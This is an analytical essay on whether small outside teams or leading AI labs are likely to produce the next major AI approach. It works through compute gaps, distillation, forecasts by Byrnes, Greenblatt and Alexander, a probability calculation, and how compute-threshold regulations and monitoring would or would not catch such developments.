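In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asked whether such efficiency could make up for a tenfold gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a new method makes both sides three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. A smaller developer can therefore catch up only through gains its larger rivals do not share.

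Better ideas are one way to get such gains. Scarce compute pushes smaller developers towards efficient methods, and they have less to lose from a risky training run. But the leaders use most of their compute for experiments, and they pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects the richer companies to innovate at least as fast as smaller ones.

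Companies can also get ideas by copying them. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and once one company has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying. But MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. A copier also has to train a new model, which may take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. People and ideas also move to the leaders, particularly from universities to companies, and the leaders can study any model that a smaller rival publishes.

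The third way is distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's skill to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or four billion word fragments. On a test of advanced science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent. Measured by the parameters used to process each word fragment, a distilled model nearly as large as R1 scored 62.1 per cent, one about a fifth of R1's size scored 49.1 per cent, and the smallest scored 33.8 per cent.

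Epoch AI guesses from this and similar cases that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It works best on the skills that tests measure, and distilled models often know fewer facts. A leader can also keep its best model private so that rivals cannot distill it. Copying and distillation mainly help a developer approach the frontier, and only new ideas offer much chance of passing it.

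The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion word fragments that way. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. But Epoch AI notes that Lambert has also argued that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese models catch up with American ones.

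Whatever the reasons, the followers are close behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on a broad index of test results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag in hacking skills was six to seven months in October. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Every model at the frontier in that time was American. Most of these followers are companies with large budgets, so a small team would normally be further behind.

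A team that only wants to match an old model needs very little computing power. Nanochat's model cost $73 to train and does about as well on tests of reasoning and knowledge as GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6x), better data (8x), better learning methods (5x) and more efficient software (2.5x). But the saving took seven years, and by then the leaders were far ahead.

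When an idea's gain grows with scale, publishing it helps the leaders most. Suppose, using the invented methods again, that an outsider has 1,000 units of compute and a leader has 10,000. If both switch from the old method to the new one, the outsider's model performs as if it had used 10,000 units of the old method, and the leader's as if it had used 1,000,000, so the leader's effective advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. If the outsider keeps the idea secret, it only matches the leader, and only until the leader works out the idea and finishes a new training run.

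## What the historical rates imply for AI forecasts

If the benefit of the next big idea in AI grows with compute, the leading labs will gain most from it, whoever has it first. Forecasters disagree about whether the benefit will grow with compute. Steven Byrnes expects an idea that needs so little compute that a small team could use it to reach superintelligence. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, expect weak early versions that need large data centres. Scott Alexander expects the leading labs to take over any new approach soon after it appears.

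### Byrnes: a small team with a better algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues from the human brain that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units that seem to run much the same learning algorithm, and nobody knows how the cortex works. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

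Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but holds them near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for a long time, because LLMs can already do so much and any flaw that kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing useful work that LLMs can't. By the time it impressed anyone, there would be little left to fix, so he estimates that getting from that point to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He guesses this would take two calendar years at most, and possibly a single training run.

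Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. That would be 2 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $54,000 at the rental price used earlier for Barnett's innovations. Tens of thousands of groups could afford it. They would not have to sell an early version to pay for the next one, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than launching it. The public might therefore not see any version of the system until it was superintelligent.

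All of this assumes that the brain's algorithm is simple, but one commenter on the essay pointed out that even a short algorithm could contain 20 separate ideas. Evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to help, so each idea should be useful by itself. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and they would still have to find the rest. Another commenter replied that inventors developed the steam engine from cruder machines, but somebody who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. This reply is convincing if researchers copy the brain closely, but less so if they reach a similar algorithm by trial and error, which is how they developed most of machine learning.

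### Christiano and Greenblatt: weaker versions first

Byrnes recounts Christiano's objection that if a far more powerful approach existed, somebody would already have found it. He concedes that technologies with very large potential profits rarely produce sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most are weak comparisons because, as with suitcases, nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improvements.

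Christiano also argues that an AI's advantages over people can make up for its defects. A system that reasons worse than a person but runs faster and in thousands of copies could transform the economy before any system matched people at everything. Byrnes answers that slow progress requires a bottleneck that lets an approach do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

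In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt suggests that an early version of a new AI paradigm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match a top expert, although it would already beat people at some tasks. Closing that gap would take a lot of research, and meanwhile anyone with a large enough data centre could use the inefficient version. Greenblatt therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also points out that LLMs took years to develop, even though their core is fairly simple and could be explained in a 30-page guide.

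Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to mix the new approach with LLMs and train it on human text, which would give useful results sooner and make progress smoother. Byrnes thinks this would do more harm than good, because a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to produce the same remark in the same situation. Greenblatt replies that developers need only find some use for the human data, whether or not brains learn that way. He seems more likely to be right here, since most successful systems, including the first AlphaGo, have combined imitation with other kinds of learning.

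Both cite the game of Go. Byrnes says that AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to far surpass everybody. Greenblatt estimates what "very little" means in compute. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the average player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. Then

extra compute needed = 10^((7.5 − 2) ÷ standard deviations gained per tenfold increase)

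Greenblatt thinks AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, which implies that covering the distance from skilled human level would take roughly 25 to 560 times as much compute. He rounds this to between 30 and 300. A team that had reached skilled human level with ten H100s would then need up to 3,000 of them, which a well-funded start-up could rent. But he expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate applied to the whole distance, the multiple would be about 38,000, far beyond the reach of a small team.

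Go's progress in calendar time gives some support to each side. One version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Greenblatt cautions that comparisons within a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast. The field as a whole took about a decade to go from the level of an average amateur in 2006 to better than any human.

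The other AI advances in the record fit Greenblatt's account better than Byrnes's. AlexNet had a weaker ancestor 14 years older, and university teams had worked on AlphaFold's main ideas for years. Byrnes can fairly reply that none of these was a brain-like system. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he argues that LLMs' long series of small efficiency gains comes from their dependence on data and compute, and he has since added that brain-like AI would not share it. If so, the history of AI is not evidence for or against his estimate, which then depends almost entirely on evidence from the brain.

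### Alexander: the leading labs absorb the idea

Alexander's argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* doesn't depend on whether LLMs can become AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can). He notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have now scaled up, so if somebody finds a new approach in 2030, any leading lab willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

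He adds that the labs already have proposals for alternatives to LLMs, but no reason to risk money on them while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, the labs would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives until one worked, and progress would resume where it had left off. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate from LLMs even if LLMs never reach AGI.

How fast followers copy leaders is some evidence for this. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the compute needed to match a given earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. The time it needs to match the leader's present model is

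years to catch up = ln 10 ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

which gives about ten months at 16-fold, seven months at 60-fold and 25 months at threefold. Critics of the estimate say that it leans heavily on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used far more compute than they needed to. But even the slowest of the three figures describes a poor follower chasing a rich leader. A leading lab that copied a small outsider would have more compute than the outsider from the start, and would need only to understand the idea and train a model.

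The histories of other industries count against Alexander's view, but less than one might expect. Incumbent aligner makers saw the new machines, invested heavily and still lost. AI labs have done better so far, and several reproduced reasoning models within months. The larger problem is that, in Alexander's account, labs ignore new approaches for as long as scaling works. Outsiders would do most of the exploring during that time, so if he is right, an outsider is more likely to originate the next approach but less likely to keep it. He also assumes that the labs would notice the new approach. In Byrnes's scenario they would have at most two years, and no product on the market to copy.

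### How long until the next approach

The rule of thumb behind Alexander's waiting times is known as Lindy's law. One way to derive the rule is to assume that the present is a random moment in the life of the current approach. Let t be the years since the approach began and x the years until the next one. The fraction of its life that has passed, t/(t + x), is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so

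chance that the wait is longer than x = t ÷ (t + x)

Setting this to a half gives the median wait, x = t. At the 25th percentile, the chance of waiting longer is three-quarters, so 4t = 3t + 3x and x = t/3. The table applies the formula to Alexander's two sizes of advance.

| | Advance as big as the transformer (t = 9) | Advance as big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 3 years | 5 years |
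| Median | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75th percentile | 27 years | 48 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 53% | 38% |

Alexander uses the top row to argue that even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as deep learning should expect a 25 per cent chance that it will be found within about five years.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that the forecast is made at a random moment in the gap between landmarks, which can be tested on Alexander's own list. The list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1968 the rule would have given a median wait of one year, but the real wait was 42. In 2009 it would have given a median of 42 years and only a 2 per cent chance of an advance in the next year, but one came in 2010. The rule is correct when averaged over every moment in a gap, because half of the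 moments fall in the first half. Near either end it can be very wrong, and nobody knows which part of a gap 2026 is in.

Another method is to assume a constant yearly rate. There have been two advances of this size since 1967, deep learning and the transformer, or about 3 per cent a year. Counting only from 2010 gives two in 16 years, or about 12 per cent a year, although starting the count at an advance inflates the rate. The chance of another within ten years is 29 per cent at the slower rate and 71 per cent at the faster one, and both of Alexander's figures lie in between.

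Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. But most of the new researchers work on LLMs, so cheaper compute is a better reason to expect a fast advance. One commenter on Byrnes's essay calculates that a training run with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and may cost $30,000 in five years, which would allow many more people to experiment at that scale. The commenter still gives AGI only about a 20 per cent chance within a decade if progress on LLMs fizzles out. On the other hand, past gains depended on compute, which Forethought treats as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future algorithmic progress.

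Byrnes's forecast for the next approach is "probably 5 to 25 years". For an advance as big as deep learning, Lindy's law gives only about a 37 per cent chance of arrival in that range, with 24 per cent before it and 39 per cent after. Byrnes admits that nobody knows the date, but his range still looks too narrow.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a failed forecast

Christiano asked why nobody had found a better approach, and Byrnes answered with a comparison to the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved since 1859 even though a proof would bring $1 million and lasting fame. He did not know whether billions of dollars would have made the difference. He also thought the proof might seem elegant in hindsight despite having taken so long to find.

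In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis predicts where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of these points fit the prediction. Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this minimum to 67.2 per cent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

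Levent Alpöge's proof came about three months later. It took up more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code for the proof-checking language Lean, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

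This partly supports Byrnes. A century and a half of failure turned out to be poor evidence that the solution was still far away, and an informed judgement three months beforehand did not show that it was near. The same could be true of a new approach to AI. But the solution came from a leading lab's language model, and Byrnes expects LLMs to remain ordinary research aids, like programming tools. Anthropic and its rivals had spent billions on general models rather than on this problem, so money helped indirectly. People who used the hypothesis in 2025 as an example of a problem that resists well-funded effort can no longer do so.

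It doesn't follow that LLMs will find the next approach to AI. A computer can check a proof line by line, while the only way to test a new learning algorithm may be to train a model with it, perhaps at large scale. Alpöge also guided much of the work. It is unclear whether the proof is elegant. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the original unreadable to humans, but a 76,000-line version was available five days later, and Michael Rubinstein checked it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A much shorter argument may still exist.

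A forecast closer to Byrnes's subject had a clearer result. In the summer of 2025, a contributor to an AI safety forum put the probability at about 75 per cent that a new kind of language model would appear by 1 February 2026. The model would match GPT-4 with at most a tenth of the parameters, would not be derived from an existing transformer, and would build on a group of new designs that included Sapient's puzzle-solving model. The probability on a prediction market for a similar question was 12 per cent and later 9.

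No publicly known model met those conditions by the deadline. The forecaster had already become less confident after the ARC Prize Foundation analysed Sapient's model, but still considered the line of research worrying. One reader had asked what base rate lay behind the prediction, meaning how often promising designs scale up and generalise. A single failure doesn't refute the general idea, but it should change how much weight people give such forecasts. For example, an observer might at first have given equal credence to the forecaster's 75 per cent and a sceptic's 10 per cent. The failure had a 25 per cent chance on the first view and a 90 per cent chance on the second, so the observer's credence in the forecaster falls from 50 per cent to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.90), or about 22 per cent.

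### Do the conditions that favour outsiders hold in AI?

The industry histories suggested six conditions under which outsiders do better. The table applies them to AI in late 2026.

| Condition | AI in late 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The new product would replace the leaders' own sales, and they see no rival close to launching it | The leading labs sell access to their best model, whatever its design, and they watch each other closely | No |
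| The leaders' main customers would rate the first versions worse | No challenger matches LLMs at general work | Yes |
| The change cuts across the leaders' teams | Nobody can tell before the approach exists | Unknown |
| A convincing trial is cheap | About half of the pretraining innovations Barnett studied were possible with GPT-2's compute, but some gains appear only at scale | Partly |
| A newcomer can obtain everything it needs to grow | Famous founders can raise billions of dollars, and university groups cannot | Partly |
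| Leaders cannot copy or buy the advance in time | Rivals reproduced reasoning models within months | No, unless the newcomer keeps it secret |

The clearest example of the second condition is AI for the physical world. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a growing number of researchers who are building "world models", which learn how objects and spaces behave. Louis Castricato gave up a doctorate in his eighth year of studying language models because he thought the fundamental research was over, and founded Overworld. Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known scientists in the field, founded World Labs. These companies' likely customers include robot makers and game developers, who are not the main customers of the leading labs. Disk-drive entrants similarly began with customers outside the incumbents' main market.

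Another example, Accelerated Understanding, does not use the transformer. Its system uses neural operators to predict how physical quantities change in space and time. Its co-founder Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, helped develop the method. According to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the company says the model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as the flagship models of Anthropic and Google. This figure measures how much physical data the model can read and has little to do with general ability. The company plans to start with industrial uses such as chip design.

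The same report shows how much money newcomers can now attract. Backers of Project Prometheus, a company that Jeff Bezos later co-founded, offered Anandkumar and her partner Benedikt Jenik 35 per cent of it, and investors planned to put in more than $2 billion at an early stage. Anandkumar and Jenik declined, and Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026. A newcomer with that much money could probably pay for a large training run, so the fifth condition is much closer to holding than it was for the Toronto group in 2012.

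Many of these newcomers have insider knowledge. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that two people who had led core model work at OpenAI and Google left to develop the next architecture. One of them, Jerry Tworek, was among the strongest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI and now thinks it has not led to AGI. A forecaster who counts organisations would call their company an entrant, but its founders know how the leading labs work and what those labs have already tried.

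The forecasters' disagreement depends most on the trial condition. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that most past efficiency gains came from changes that help more at larger scale. If the next approach resembles these, the conditions favour an outsider as originator and a leading lab as eventual leader. If Byrnes is right about compute, then trials need little compute, a newcomer needs almost nothing to grow, and leaders have little time to copy, so three of the six conditions would move in the outsider's favour.

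### An illustrative calculation

The arguments so far can be turned into a rough calculation of how likely it is that an outsider begins the next approach and stays ahead with it. The inputs below are judgements, and the result is an illustration, not a forecast. Let r be the yearly rate of new approaches as big as deep learning or the transformer, s the share that outsiders begin, and k the chance that the outsider is still ahead two years later, before a leading lab has copied or bought the idea. Then

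chance over ten years = 1 − e^(−10 × r × s × k)

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, new approaches per year | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Two since 1967, or two since 2010 |
| s, outsiders' share | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | The range from the counts of radical innovations |
| k, chance of staying ahead | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | Entrants' record in other markets and in AI |

Each middle value is roughly the geometric mean of the low and high ones. There is little evidence for k. Sood and Tellis's figure for entrants that overtook the leading seller was 16 per cent. Of the three AI outsiders that succeeded with a new approach, only DeepMind, with AlphaGo, was still ahead after two years, and it had Google's funding. The low value of k allows for a small team without such a backer.

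The chance over ten years is 2.8 per cent with every input at its middle value, 0.4 per cent with every input low, and 21 per cent with every input high. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of new approaches | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Outsiders' share | 1.8% | 4.6% |
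| Chance of staying ahead | 1.2% | 6.9% |

The forecast depends most on the chance that an outsider stays ahead and least on the outsiders' share of radical innovations, which economists and historians have measured most carefully. A better count of who introduced radical innovations would therefore improve the forecast very little, while better evidence on how long outsiders keep a lead would improve it more.

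Leaving out k gives the chance that an outsider starts a new approach within ten years, whether or not it stays ahead. That chance is 21 per cent at the middle values, and 7 and 54 per cent at the extremes. On these figures, an outsider is about seven times as likely to start the next approach as to start it and stay ahead.

Byrnes's argument is about k. If he is right, leaders would have neither the time nor the information to copy, and k might be 0.8, which raises the middle result from 2.8 to 17 per cent. A forecaster who gives him only a 10 per cent chance of being right would use a k of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.19 and get 4.4 per cent. So even a forecaster who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong can't ignore his argument, because a small credence in it raises the result by more than half.

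The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but they are not. An approach that needs little compute would be easier for outsiders to begin and also harder for leaders to overtake by scale, so s and k would probably be high together. The result also concerns only who leads. An outsider could lead without a leap in capability, and the historical record suggests such leaps are rare.

### Sudden advances in the International AI Safety Report

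The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for governments, discusses sudden advances mainly as a forecasting problem. In its example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, while their overall performance was improving steadily. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. The arithmetic improvement came from a change in the prompt, so anybody with access to a strong model could have found it. An outsider can therefore cause a surprise without building a model, a possibility that Byrnes, Greenblatt and Alexander mostly leave aside.

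The review also includes four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD considers plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each depends partly on new algorithms. A lack of major breakthroughs is one possible cause of the stall, and in the fastest scenario significant breakthroughs amplify the gains from scaling. The historical parallel for the fastest scenario is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 because of new sequencing methods.

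However, all four scenarios, even the fastest, assume that no outsider's method replaces existing approaches to AI. The middle values above give a 9 per cent chance that an outsider begins a new approach in the next four years, and about a 1 per cent chance that an outsider does so and stays ahead. Leaving out this possibility therefore matters little in a forecast for 2030, but it would matter more in one for 2040.

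The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a pilot survey on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 per cent chance. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8 per cent, rising to 18 per cent if AI systems come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. In AI Impacts' terms, six years of progress in two would be a four-year leap. The respondents were therefore quite doubtful about a jump much smaller than most in the historical catalogues.

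The review estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. It concludes that, at the upper bound, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, and advises regulators to adopt rules that would survive such a change. The 10- to 100-fold range looks too low for the upper bound, because over four years it corresponds to a yearly gain of about 1.8- to 3.2-fold, while a sixfold yearly gain would give about 1,300-fold. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 8 × 10²² in 2030, slightly less than DeepMind's researchers used to find the Chinchilla laws.

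## Watching for surprises outside the leading labs

Most current rules on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so rapid gains in efficiency would let capable models fall below the threshold. The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which cost about $27 million and $270 million at the rental price used earlier for Barnett's innovations. The table compares these thresholds with some real and hypothetical systems. The figure for today's leading models comes from EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

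| System | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments for the first transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | No | No |
| Byrnes's guess for a human-level system | 2 × 10²² | No | No |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Leading models in late 2026 | About 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |

R1 alarmed investors across the technology industry, yet it is below both thresholds.

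### What the rules look at

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. These rules could therefore apply to a small developer, but only after somebody had noticed its model. The Act also exempts research on systems not yet on the market, so it would not cover a team that kept its system in the laboratory.

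California's SB 53 requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents. Those with revenue of more than $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern. The revenue test exempts start-ups that have plenty of money but few sales. AMI Labs, with about $1 billion, could afford several training runs of 10²⁶ operations, but it would not have to publish a plan until its revenue passed the threshold. A team whose new approach needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations would not have to report incidents either.

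Congress has passed no comparable federal law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of both houses in January. One candidate is a draft bill linked to Anthropic that would let courts halt a model for 45 days. It sets thresholds of 10²⁵ operations for compute and $500 million for revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

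The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability, with no test of size, revenue or compute. The National Security Agency (NSA) develops classified tests of that ability and decides how well a model must do on them to qualify. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order may not be read as creating a compulsory licence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework voluntary in form but also the administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release.

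This order could cover a model made by a two-person company, which makes it the best fit for an outsider with a new approach. But the company would have to volunteer, and it might not know that its model was dangerous. The tests also measure only hacking, so they would miss a system that learned quickly but had not yet learned to hack.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws built on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. The passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) apply to "frontier AI companies" and "frontier" models, so coverage of small developers would depend on how Congress defined "frontier".

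For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered in September either limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei now prefers the second method, with an expert agency in charge, because it rewards companies for making models safer. A capability threshold could also cover outsiders who need too little compute to be affected by a compute limit, provided the agency had tested their models.

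The speed limit would barely affect an outsider. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A researcher developing a different algorithm without much help from AI would lose no time, so the rule would slightly improve that researcher's position relative to the leading labs.

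### Why the rules aim at large developers

Compliance has fixed costs, which small firms have less revenue to cover. A $2 million yearly audit, for example, would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations on these grounds, arguing that it would burden developers of much weaker systems and favour the established companies, which could absorb the cost more easily.

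A few developers also have the strongest models. Under the present approach, the leading labs produce most advances and smaller developers take months to reproduce them, so a regulator who watches the leading labs will see most new dangers there first.

There is also little evidence on which to base rules for an approach nobody has invented. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's earlier support for disclosure laws over stricter ones. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take, and feared that detailed rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough to require tests of large models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Nobody has similar evidence about a successor to language models.

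These are good reasons to put most of the effort into large developers, but a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1). Regulators can lower the threshold to compensate, but it then covers more and more firms with ordinary products, which is Sacks's complaint. To cover the system Byrnes imagines, they would have to set it so low that it also covered tens of thousands of groups, nearly all of them harmless.

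### Other triggers

A law can apply to companies instead of single models. Amodei's demand that every frontier company admit outside evaluators and the requirement to assess models that a company uses only internally both work this way. Such rules close a gap for the leading labs, whose most capable systems may never go on sale, but they don't cover outsiders unless the definition of a covered company includes something other than size.

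Capability tests work better for outsiders in principle, but someone has to have the model to test it. A government could test a model with published weights without asking. To test a private one, it needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal duty, and the developer has to know that the duty applies. A cheap public test that any team could run itself would help developers find out. A team of any size would have to notify the agency if its system passed, and would otherwise have nothing more to do. The order's tests cannot serve this purpose because they are classified, so developers cannot run them on their own models.

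Incident reports take no work until something goes wrong, so a law could reasonably require them from everybody. Amodei's June proposals include prompt reports of safety incidents in the four risk areas, and the November ones include public disclosure of serious incidents. Neither requirement has to depend on compute. Reports would be useful if a new approach caused small accidents first, as weaker early versions probably would. They would be of little use in Byrnes's scenario, where people might be unable to respond to any incident after the first serious one.

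Liability already applies to small developers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough by itself. It deters small firms least, since a start-up with $5 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage and so has less reason to prevent it. Requiring insurance would restore some of that incentive, although insurers would struggle to price the risk of an unfamiliar system.

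Voluntary limits do not bind outsiders. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they specify no government role or means of enforcement, so the limits would apply only to companies that chose to adopt them.

### Can anyone regulate small-scale research?

Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to watch for surprises outside the leading labs. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the path to human-level AI depends on researchers who experiment with small "toy" models and publish the results online. He calls regulating that activity "a hell of an ask" and considers it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also expects little benefit from governments knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs. Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations he studied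 would have survived strict limits on compute gives Byrnes's view some support, at least for language models.

Byrnes also worries about public campaigns against AI. These campaigns focus on language models, so researchers who want to replace language models can present themselves as allies. He says that almost everyone he can think of who is doing this work describes it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes they are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade regulators too.

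Banning this research does look impractical. It would mean policing ordinary computers and scientific papers in every country because of a danger that most AI researchers don't accept. But the position is less hopeless than Byrnes suggests, for three reasons.

If Greenblatt is right that early versions of a new approach would need a large data centre, monitoring what runs in large data centres would give early warning. This monitoring is worth doing for language models anyway, so a government can do it without deciding between Greenblatt and Byrnes.

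A rule can also apply after the research stage. A researcher who publishes a toy model would have no duties, but one who scales it up and finds that it passes a public capability test would have to report it. Byrnes would answer that there may be only months between the two steps and no reason for the team to announce anything. The strength of this objection depends on whether the new approach develops that quickly or as slowly as AlexNet or AlphaFold did.

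Watching research is also much easier than regulating it. The researchers Byrnes worries about post their work publicly online, so a small group of analysts could follow it without new legal powers and without asking researchers to describe their own work as dangerous. Given his point about safety-sounding language, the analysts would have to judge each project by its results and ignore its stated purpose.

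### Signals that could give warning

Several of the advances described earlier had a public precursor.

| Advance | Earlier public sign | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | LeNet, 1998 | 14 years |
| AlphaGo's first professional victory, 2015 | Papers on neural networks for Go, December 2014 | 10 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The transformer, 2017 | 3 years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | AlphaFold's win at the 2018 contest | 2 years |
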